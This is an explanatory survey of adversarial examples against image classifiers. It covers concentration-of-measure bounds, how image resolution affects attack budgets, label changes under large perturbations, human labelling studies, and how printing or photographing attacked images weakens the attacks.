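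With 31 values, no budget is enough, because even moving each value across the whole pixel range, from 0 to 1 or back, would change the score by only 0.31. The scaling law leaves out this limit, so it becomes unreliable when the required changes approach the width of the pixel range.

The law also explains why the success rate stayed high until the attacker lost about nine tenths of the values. Undefended networks usually have adversarial examples far inside the standard ball, so an attacker can lose much of the effective budget and still reach one. With a defended model, the attacker has less budget to spare, so the success rate should start to fall after fewer values are lost.

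The law fails under ℓ1, where the exponent 1/q becomes zero and restricted access would have no effect on the required budget. In the linear case, an ℓ1 attacker puts the whole budget on the value with the largest weight, and a random tenth of the values probably excludes that one. If the weights follow a bell curve, the largest weight in a random tenth of 3,072 values is about 18% smaller than the largest overall, so the required budget rises by a factor of about 1.2. Godfrey and colleagues found that an estimate of this kind fitted the smallest sets on MNIST fairly well but overcorrected for larger ones.

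The search method may have caused some of the ℓ1 failures. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the success rate fell at the highest ℓ1 budgets, which cannot happen with a perfect attack because a larger ball contains every point of a smaller one. The step size caused a similar problem. With some standard settings, PGD never reached the edge of the ball, so it used a budget well below ε. The researchers therefore based the step size on the number of steps and, for ℓ∞, also on the number of open values.

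All these figures are for randomly chosen values. An attacker who can pick the values would take those with the largest gradients. If a tenth of the weights in a linear classifier make up half of their ℓ1 norm, an attacker who changes only the corresponding values needs twice the ℓ∞ budget of one who changes every value. With a random tenth, the attacker would need about ten times the budget.

### Concentration of measure

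Researchers have also studied what happens when the attacker can change every input value and the number of values grows. They mainly use concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space.

The standard example is the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions. Any set covering half of this surface, together with all points within a distance of 0.1 along the surface, covers at least 99.6% of it. If a classifier assigns half the surface to one class, nearly every point of that class is therefore within 0.1 of the boundary. An irregular boundary is no safer, because a hemisphere gains the least area of any half when expanded this way.

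Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a version for images, which are points in a cube with one side of length 1 for each input value. Their argument has three steps:

1. Pick a class to which the classifier gives at most half the cube. The other classes then fill at least half.
2. Points further than ε from the other classes have a total volume of at most exp(−πε²) / (2πε), measured in ℓ2.
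3. If the probability density of the class never exceeds U, at most U times this volume of its images can be safe.

A random image of the class is therefore either misclassified already or within ε of a point with a different prediction, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent where its proof has π. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a typing error and uses π.

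With ε = 1 and U = 1, the exponential term is exp(−π) = 0.0432, and dividing it by 2π gives 0.0069, so at least 99.3% of images are within reach. An ℓ2 distance of 1 is small for an image, at twice the standard budget for CIFAR-10.

However, a density bound of 1 is the lowest possible, and means the images of the class are spread evenly over the whole cube, like television static. Two such classes would be identical, so no classifier could tell them apart. If two classes divide the cube equally, each has a density of 2. The table gives the guaranteed share for higher densities.

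| Density bound U | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 71.0% | 98.6% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | no guarantee | 93.1% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 99.97% |

The guarantee is much weaker for other norms. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the same formula gives a negative number even with U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof would not help much, because some sets in the cube grow this slowly under ℓ∞. For attacks that change only a few values, their bound is 1 − 2U · exp(−ε²/d), where ε is the number of changed values. With U = 1 and 3,072 values, the attacker needs 128 changes for a 99% guarantee, far more than real attacks use on CIFAR-10.

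The theorem also doesn't determine the true label of the nearby point. If the classifier is perfect, that point belongs to another class, so it isn't an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues review a related group of theorems that avoid this problem by showing that most correctly classified inputs lie close to the region the classifier gets wrong. These theorems require a classifier that makes some errors, and they too assume that the data are spread widely enough for concentration of measure to apply.

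### When the data fill a tiny part of the space

In photographs, unlike in static, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Real images therefore occupy a very small part of the cube of possible pixel values, and their density there is very high.

Even a mild restriction on the images makes the bound useless. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a class of images can take only half its range. The class then fits in a box of volume 2^(−3072), so its density is at least 2^3072. The formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches 26, which is large enough for the attacker to change every value by almost half the pixel range.

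Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that this kind of crowding is necessary for robustness. They assume that the data lie in a ball of radius 1 and that some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under ℓ2 attacks of size ε. For at least one class, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images must then lie in a set of volume C · exp(−dε), where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localised, a term that avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

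The proof relies on the fact that most of a high-dimensional shape's volume lies near its boundary. Safe images must lie at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to their class. If that region is a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and ε is 0.01, all the safe images must fit into about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume.

Localisation alone doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes might be concentrated in the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. If each class is concentrated in its own small set and few of its images fall within 2ε of another class's set, a robust classifier exists. Their proof doesn't give a general way to train one.

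They also construct a case where the bound of Shafahi and colleagues fails. The data lie on a sphere. Class 1 surrounds a point P out to a distance of 0.1, with a density that grows without limit towards P, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest. The unlimited density makes the bound uninformative, yet a flat cut through the sphere at a distance of 0.1 from P separates the classes robustly. An attacker with ε = 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of class 1 across the cut. In high dimensions, almost all of class 2 is much too far from the cut to be pushed across it.

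Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes are localised. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/d, where d is the number of dimensions. If λ stays above a positive constant as d grows, the volume shrinks exponentially with d. The method needed more images than dimensions, so they used low resolutions and applied flips, rotations, crops and filters to produce at least 30,000 images per class.

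For a set of vegetable-seed photographs, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. A box with equal sides would have the same volumes with a side length of 0.45 at the lower resolution and 0.05 at the higher one. Two other datasets gave similar results. With λ = 0.80, the concentration bound is uninformative unless the mean squared change per value exceeds about 0.25, whereas attacks typically succeed at 0.0001 or less.

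So real classes violate the assumption behind the inevitability theorems, but it is still unknown whether they satisfy the conditions for a robust classifier. The box for the whole seed dataset shrank almost as fast as the boxes for single classes, with λ rising from 0.43 to 2.31. The researchers consider measuring the separation between real classes generally intractable.

### Higher resolution in theory and in practice

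In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected to the idea that more dimensions make attacks easier. The usual argument is that many tiny changes add up to a large change in a linear score, and that more input values allow more changes. They replied that the score also grows with the number of values, so the ratio of the change to the score stays the same.

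To test this, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then at 200 by 200, filling in the new pixels by interpolation. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, the attack needed an ℓ2 distance of 4.6 at the low resolution and 31 at the high one. Both distances correspond to a typical change of 0.16 per pixel, even though the larger image has 51 times as many pixels.

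Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for every classifier. If each pixel becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, the ℓ2 distance at which all classifiers fail grows by a factor of exactly b, and the change per pixel stays the same. A high-resolution classifier can average each block back to one pixel and apply the low-resolution classifier.

The two theories predict different effects when resolution rises from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. If the objection is right, the mean squared change per value stays constant and the total ℓ2 distance grows by a factor of 6.25. If the density of the classes stayed bounded, concentration of measure would keep the total distance roughly constant, and the mean squared change per value could fall by a factor of 39.

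Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran this comparison on photographs. They reduced large originals to four resolutions, which kept the content the same. Their datasets were VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 dishes) and ResynthDB (pictures from 10 image generators, where the task is to name the generator). For each dataset, they trained 64 networks, one for every combination of four architectures, four resolutions and four defence settings (none, adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising). They then altered each image in small gradient steps until the prediction changed, and recorded the mean squared perturbation that was enough to change the prediction for 90% of the images.

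The table gives this figure for the most robust network at each resolution, with the corresponding total ℓ2 distance in brackets.

| Resolution | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ (2.9) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ (2.0) | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ (0.9) |
| 128 × 128 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ (2.2) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ (2.7) | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ (1.4) |
| 256 × 256 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ (3.8) | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ (4.1) | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ (1.1) |
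| 400 × 400 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ (4.6) | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ (5.2) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ (1.3) |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of 15 for VegSeed, 6 for Food-30 and 22 for ResynthDB, so the results lie between the two predictions. In all three datasets, attacks at 400 by 400 needed a smaller change to each value than at 64 by 64, but a larger total ℓ2 distance. If the ℓ2 budget stayed fixed at 3 while the resolution of the food photographs rose, these attacks would fail more often.

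The size of the effect also depends on the network. In VegSeed, the most robust architecture at the lowest resolution was not the same as at the other resolutions, which exaggerates the trend. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone, the drop is about 6 instead of 15. By contrast, an undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB became easier to attack by both measures, as the total distance fell from 0.29 to 0.16. All these distances are upper bounds because they come from attacks.

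The ResynthDB figure for 400 by 400 pixels corresponds to a typical change of 0.46 of an 8-bit level per value, so rounding to whole levels would erase much of the perturbation.

These data count against Tanay and Griffin's calculation as a prediction about neural networks, although it still holds for linear classifiers. A sharper photograph contains new detail, which their enlarged digits did not, and a network may learn to rely on fine patterns that are easy to disturb. But extra detail can't be the whole explanation, because when Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, ordinarily trained networks became much easier to attack, even though the best possible classifier would not have. With adversarial training, the distance required for a successful attack doubled each time the image's side length doubled, as their theorem predicts.

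In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) propose an explanation based on the fact that images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have values. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values (the ambient dimension) but, by one estimate, vary in only about 28 independent ways (the intrinsic dimension). In the remaining directions, the training data do little to determine where the decision boundary runs, so it may end up close to the images. For two-layer networks, they proved that the ℓ∞ change needed in these directions goes to zero as the gap between the two dimensions grows, while their bound on the ℓ2 change levels off.

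They tested this by adding a plain grey border to MNIST digits, which adds input values but no information. As the border widened, the ℓ2 distance needed to fool the network fell and then levelled off. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs. As the image size increased from 64 by 64 to 320 by 320 pixels, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose only from 21 to 23, but the networks became more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks.

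More dimensions therefore give a network more ways to make errors, but they don't make those errors inevitable. Adversarial training adds examples in the neglected directions, which removed the effect on enlarged digits. It was usually the best defence on the photographs used by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, but the required change per value still fell. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the networks' architecture.

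### The extra cost of a chosen target

A targeted attack has to reach the region of one particular class, which may be a small part of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the concentration argument to this case. If the target region fills a share V of the cube, the attacker needs an extra ℓ2 distance of at most about √(ln(1/V)/π), which is 1.48 when V is one thousandth.

This extra distance doesn't depend on the number of values. An attacker allowed a mean squared change of 10⁻⁴ has an ℓ2 budget of 1.1 at 64 by 64 pixels and 6.9 at 400 by 400, so an extra 1.48 matters much less at the higher resolution. But the theorem assumes a bounded density, so it has the same weakness as the untargeted version.

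The experiments used the same networks as before. The table gives the mean squared change for a targeted attack divided by that for an untargeted one, averaged over all target classes.

| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Food-30 | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| ResynthDB | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |

Taking square roots shows that a targeted perturbation is about 1.5 to 2 times as long as an untargeted one, or 1.7 to 2.5 times as long for the hardest target class. In practice, targeted attacks succeeded for every combination of original and target class.

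The researchers emphasise that the difference between the two figures shrinks as resolution rises. This is weak evidence for their theorem, because both figures fall and their difference would shrink even if their ratio stayed the same. The ratio is a better test, and it fell clearly for VegSeed and Food-30. For ResynthDB it ended higher than it began, though the researchers note that the changes there are small enough for numerical errors to affect the ratio. The targeted attacks also used a fixed step size while the untargeted ones used a tuned one, so part of the gap may come from a less efficient search.

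On Food-30 at 400 by 400 pixels, untargeted attacks on the most robust network need an ℓ2 distance of 5.2 to reach 90% success, and targeted attacks need 8.5. With a budget of 7, the network would therefore look very weak against untargeted attacks and noticeably stronger against targeted ones.

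## When the ball is so large that the true label changes

A larger budget makes misclassification easier, except for weak attacks such as a single gradient step, which can overshoot. But a large enough ball also contains images that show a different object, or nothing recognisable. The original label no longer fits these images, so a model that changes its answer may be right.

### The budget that turns every image grey

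When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.5 can set every pixel to 0.5, which turns every photograph into the same plain grey picture. The classifier gives this picture one label, which is wrong for all the photographs from other classes, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the largest class. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally large, that limit is 10%. Carlini and colleagues use this limit to check published results. If a defence has a reported accuracy of 30% at ε = 0.5, the attack used to evaluate it was faulty.

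Low-contrast images turn grey sooner. If all the values in a foggy photograph lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a budget of 0.1 erases it.

No classifier can be robust on two images with different labels if they are at most 2ε apart. The image halfway between them lies in both ε-balls, so any label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of the two. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, Carlini and colleagues report a median ℓ2 distance of less than 9 between a digit and the most similar image of a different digit. An attacker with a budget of 9 can therefore replace at least half of the digits with a real image of a different digit, and even with a budget of 4.5, no classifier can be robust on both images in such a pair.

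On some datasets, people can no longer tell what an image shows well before ε reaches 0.5. Carlini and colleagues note that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, while people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3.

### Three definitions of a successful attack

Let f(x) be the model's answer for an image and c(x) its true label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example x′:

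- prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′)
- corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x)

Suppose a model correctly labels a photograph "cat" before the attack. The table shows which definitions count the altered image as a success for the attacker.

| Altered image shows | Model answers | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | dog | yes | yes | yes |
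| a dog | dog | yes | no | yes |
| a dog | cat | no | yes | no |

When an attack perturbs an image of a cat, the result is an adversarial example in the strict sense only if the image still shows a cat and the model mislabels it, for example as "dog". Benchmarks use the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the model's answer with the original label. If the perturbation has turned the cat into a dog, they therefore count the answer "dog" as a failure and the answer "cat" as correct.

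For an accurate model and a small ball, the three definitions nearly coincide, because for almost every input the model is correct, f(x) = c(x), and the perturbation preserves the true label, c(x′) = c(x). As ε grows, the true label no longer stays the same throughout the ball. A perfect classifier still has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, but under the other two, an attacker can succeed against it by changing an image of a cat into an image of a dog.

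### Attacks on a linear classifier that leave the truth alone

Vilucchio and colleagues calculate how much more budget an attacker needs when the true label must stay the same. In their simplest setting, the true label depends on the sign of a score w⋆·x, and a model with weights ŵ predicts the sign of ŵ·x. They call an attack consistent if it flips the model's prediction and leaves w⋆·x unchanged.

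A consistent perturbation δ satisfies w⋆·δ = 0. Subtracting any multiple ν of the true weights from the model's weights therefore doesn't alter the effect of δ on the model's score:

ŵ·δ = (ŵ − νw⋆)·δ ≤ ε · ‖ŵ − νw⋆‖*

This limit holds for every ν, so the smallest value of the right-hand side is the one that matters. Vilucchio and colleagues prove that an attacker can reach it, which gives the condition:

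a consistent attack exists if and only if ε · min over ν of ‖ŵ − νw⋆‖* ≥ |ŵ·x|.

The minimum is the dual-norm distance from the model's weights to the line through the origin and the true weights. The threshold for an unrestricted attack has ‖ŵ‖*, the dual norm of the model's weights, in place of this distance.

Keeping the true score fixed is stricter than keeping the true label, because a score can shrink without changing sign. For example, suppose the input is two real numbers, the true weights are w⋆ = (1, 0) and the model's weights are ŵ = (4, 3). The true label is then positive whenever the first number is positive. At x = (0.2, 1), the true score is 0.2 and the model's score is 4 × 0.2 + 3 × 1 = 3.8, so the model is right. The model's weights have an ℓ2 norm of 5 and an ℓ1 norm of 7, and their distance from the line through the origin and w⋆ is 3 in both norms.

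| What the attacker must preserve | Smallest ℓ2 budget | Smallest ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3.8/5 = 0.76 | 3.8/7 ≈ 0.54 |
| the true label | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| the true score | 3.8/3 ≈ 1.27 | 3.8/3 ≈ 1.27 |

The smallest successful ℓ2 attack ends at (−0.41, 0.54), where the first value is negative and the true label has changed too. To keep the label, the attacker has to bring the second value down to zero while the first stays just above zero. To keep the score, the attacker may lower only the second value, to −0.27. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.9 can flip this model's prediction, but the new prediction is always correct.

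If the model's weights were (4, 0), their distance from the line would be zero, and no consistent attack would be possible at any budget. The attacker could flip the prediction only by changing the sign of the first value, which would also change the true label.

In high dimensions, a model needs weights very close in direction to the true ones to get this protection. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with a typical length of 1, and the model's weights have a correlation of 0.99 with the true weights (an angle of about 8 degrees). According to the formula Vilucchio and colleagues derive for Gaussian inputs, a consistent ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.1 exists for about 4% of inputs in 10 dimensions and 57% in 3,072 dimensions. They add that a finite training set generally leaves some misalignment, though errors from consistent attacks fall as the training set grows.

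### What people see in attacked images

Nobody can write down the true weights for photographs, so researchers ask people to label the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues did this for the network that scores 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They took the 2,629 test images that it misclassified under AutoAttack and showed the attacked versions to three members of their team and to GPT-4, an AI model that can read images. Each chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later also classified the unaltered versions.

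An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set of 10,000. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, so the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

The researchers then estimated a human score for the whole test set. They assumed people would correctly label the 7,371 images the network got right, and added the average number of the remaining images that the three people labeled correctly.

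| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The 90.46% is close to the limit that the same researchers extrapolated from their training runs, and they conclude that a perfect score on this benchmark is impossible. Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points, so the network is still 17 points behind people. Label changes explain why the limit is below 100%, but not why the network is so far below that limit.

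The estimate is rough, partly because three researchers from the team are a small and unusual sample. They also misread some of the unaltered images. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, which implies that they would have misread roughly 300 to 400 of the 2,629 without any attack. Three or four points of the ten-point shortfall therefore come from images that were already hard to read. However, AutoAttack searched for the network's mistakes and not for label changes, so other balls may contain invalid images that it did not find.

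A person can notice a perturbation and still see the same object. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 online participants whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person saw ten photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, each in its original form and attacked at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Participants did poorly at the two smallest budgets, but they spotted most of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

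These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The participants had seen examples of altered images beforehand, knew what to look for, and saw each bird five times. The experiment also doesn't test whether the true label changed, since a person can notice coloured speckles on a sparrow and still recognise the sparrow.

Elsayed and colleagues tested larger perturbations, with ε = 32/255, on 38 people who saw each ImageNet photograph for only 63 to 71 milliseconds. A burst of random patterns then cut short any further processing, and the viewers chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, some of which had an added layer that imitates the blur at the edge of human vision.

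Viewers made more mistakes on the attacked images than on the originals. To check whether the perturbation simply made the pictures harder to see, the researchers also added it upside down. The flipped pattern has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the image, and it caused fewer mistakes. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the unflipped pattern than with the flipped one. In another test, the photograph belonged to neither class on offer, and viewers chose the attacker's target class more often than expected by chance.

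Elsayed and colleagues count these as real mistakes because people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. That reasoning depends on a slower, more reliable observer to determine the correct label. If the viewer's considered answer defines the label, no image can fool the viewer, so an attack on people with no time limit would need a standard other than human labelling, as they point out.

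A budget of 32/255 usually left the label intact in this experiment, while 8/255 destroyed it for hundreds of CIFAR-10 images. Whether a perturbation changes the label depends on its pattern as well as its size. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) collects cases in which a modest budget altered what people see. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers. On ImageNet, 16/255 could make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, while random noise of that size meant nothing to a viewer. The effect also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily, so invalid images may become more common as defences improve.

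### Label changes that the model misses

If the true label changes and the model's answer doesn't, the model is wrong, but an ordinary attack never detects the error. Tramèr and colleagues call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example, the reverse of the usual kind, in which the model's answer changes and the true label doesn't. In the two-value example above, moving x from (0.2, 1) to just past (0, 1) takes an ℓ2 distance of just over 0.2 and makes the true label negative, but the model's score is still about 3.0. A certificate could correctly prove that the model's prediction is constant for every ε below 0.76, but once ε exceeds 0.2, part of the ball has a different true label.

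Robustness to small changes does not stop a classifier from missing changes that alter the true label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains why, using a classifier that multiplies the input by a matrix. The classifier's sensitivity depends on the direction the matrix stretches most, while the changes it misses depend on the direction the matrix stretches least, including any direction flattened to zero. In a general matrix, the largest and smallest amounts of stretching are independent.

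Tramèr and colleagues built such inputs for MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, they searched the training set for the closest image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the test digit towards it within the budget. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and untouched digits. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit.

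| Attack | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels changed on average | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

They ran several models on the automatically altered digits whose label had changed. At ε = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of these digits, and a network trained with PGD at that budget agreed on none. There were only 21 such digits, but the pattern was the same for the 37 at ε = 0.4. In another test, with training budgets from 0 to 0.4, networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

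One of the models was certified robust on 87% of the test set at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that budget, it kept the original label 96% of the time, consistent with its certificate, but agreed with people on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, which is about chance. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model's label stays the same, and on many of these images the label should have changed.

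Such a model can still do well on ordinary test data. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so in-between shapes rarely occur. Some crude features are also very stable. Tramèr and colleagues found that the number of pixels brighter than one half helps identify an 8, even after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, although this count has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the models closer to human judgement, but the ones trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

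### The case for and against norm balls

A norm ball approximates the set of images that look the same as the original, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single budget makes the approximation good. In one example, a change with ℓ2 norm 19 replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. If a model's prediction stays the same under every change of that size, it will give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch. But a model that is robust only to smaller changes may misclassify the photograph when harmless noise is added.

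A better distance would have to place each image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, anyone could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing this distance is as hard as solving the classification task. They suggest that defending against norm-bounded attacks may never lead to models that withstand arbitrary attacks.

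Carlini and colleagues accept that norm balls match real threats poorly, but they defend them as a test because the ball has an exact definition, which lets other researchers refute claims about it. They also consider it almost certain that a model that fails inside the ball will fail against realistic attackers, although success inside the ball proves much less. This argument is sound when the true label stays the same throughout the ball. It becomes less convincing as ε grows, because a "failure" on an image that has become a different object is not evidence of weakness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the true label can change for enough images to limit the highest achievable score, but most of the network's errors are still real errors.

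Researchers can also ask people to check each altered image instead of limiting perturbations to a ball. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, altered images by perturbing the internal activations of BigGAN, an image generator. Perturbing its early layers changes shapes and scenery, while perturbing its late layers changes fine texture. They increased the perturbation until a classifier gave a chosen wrong answer, and five people then voted on whether the image still showed the original object.

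The table gives the average size of perturbation that caused the wrong answer, measured on the generator's activations. All three classifiers are ResNet-50 networks.

| Classifier | Early layers (shapes) | Late layers (texture) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89 | 7.4 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 33 | 141 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 29 | 102 |

Training against small pixel changes made the classifiers much harder to fool with texture but much easier to fool with shapes. A test confined to norm balls would have shown only the improvement. However, testing with generated pictures requires human judges for every image, and they rejected more than a quarter of the pictures before any attack because they couldn't recognise the intended object.

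Whether the change has to be invisible depends on who sees the input. Redgrave and Czajka consider attacks with small budgets more dangerous when a human operator watches the system, because the operator would notice a larger change. If no one looks at the input, as with malware, a conspicuous change may work just as well. Elsayed and colleagues stress that the definition of an adversarial example never required the change to be invisible.

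## When the attack covers too few transformations

PGD optimises for one exact view, so it can find an adversarial input well within the perturbation budget that stops fooling the model once someone prints, rotates, compresses or photographs it.

### Why a small change of view undoes the attack

In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) offer an explanation. A network's scores are nearly linear close to an image, so the score of a transformed adversarial image is roughly the sum of one part from the object and another from the perturbation. Networks learn from objects at many positions and sizes, which keeps the object's part stable when the view changes, but they have no such training on perturbations.

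The linear classifier has 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and a margin of 0.5. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers its score by 0.96, to −0.46. Shifting the attacked image one pixel to the right can undo this. If the object still contributes 0.5 and neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, about half of the pixel changes now raise the score instead of lowering it. The total effect of the attack typically shrinks to about 0.02, so the prediction is correct again.

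Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. A checkerboard pattern of +8 and −8 levels disappears when each block of four pixels becomes one, while a broad area of +8 stays as it is. JPEG compression also discards mostly fine detail.

Luo and colleagues measured three ImageNet networks' top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the model's five best guesses. The attack reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 78.4% to 0.5%, and cropping the attacked images to the object restored it to 78.0%. The other two networks recovered from about 1% to 83%. Shifting an image that was already cropped worked almost as well, so removing the background was not the main reason for the recovery.

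These attacks used the smallest perturbation the search could find, which barely crosses the decision boundary, so weakening it slightly was enough to make the attack fail. When the perturbations had a fixed size, close to the limit of what people notice, cropping or shifting restored only 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. To fool the networks after the crop, the perturbation had to be about five to eight times as large.

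### The destruction rate

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced a measure of this loss called the destruction rate. Among images that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, the destruction rate is the share that the model classifies correctly again once the attacked images are transformed. If an attack fools a model on 60 images it had classified correctly, and the model classifies 45 of them correctly after the attacked images are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 45/60, or 75%.

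They printed attacked ImageNet images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and cropped each picture automatically. The camera pointed roughly straight at the page in normal indoor light, so this was a mild test. The table gives the destruction rates for about 100 randomly chosen images per setting. The basic iterative attack is an early form of PGD, and the least-likely-class attack is a version that targets the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

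| Attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

The attack that lowered accuracy most on digital images lowered it least after the images were printed and photographed. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the iterative least-likely-class attack left the model with 1.0% accuracy on the digital files but 60.0% on the photographs. The single-step attack left accuracy at about 36% on both. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

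High confidence in the wrong answer did not make an iterative attack more robust either. When the researchers selected only images that the model misclassified with a probability of at least 0.8, the destruction rate of the basic iterative attack at 16/255 rose from 40.4% to 60.0%.

In simulation, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the single-step and basic iterative examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% of the examples from iterative attacks.

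### The dispute over moving cameras

A car's camera sees a road sign from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this variation makes physical attacks largely harmless to autonomous vehicles. They attacked YOLO, an object detector (a model that locates and names objects in a scene). They perturbed 100 pictures of stop signs, using much larger budgets than usual, then printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. Because the prints were smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign.

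| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Single gradient step | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, an optimiser that seeks small perturbations | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved detection at 0.5 metres but had almost no effect at 1.5 metres. Its destruction rate rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one. The longer distance is a poor test, though, because the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs there.

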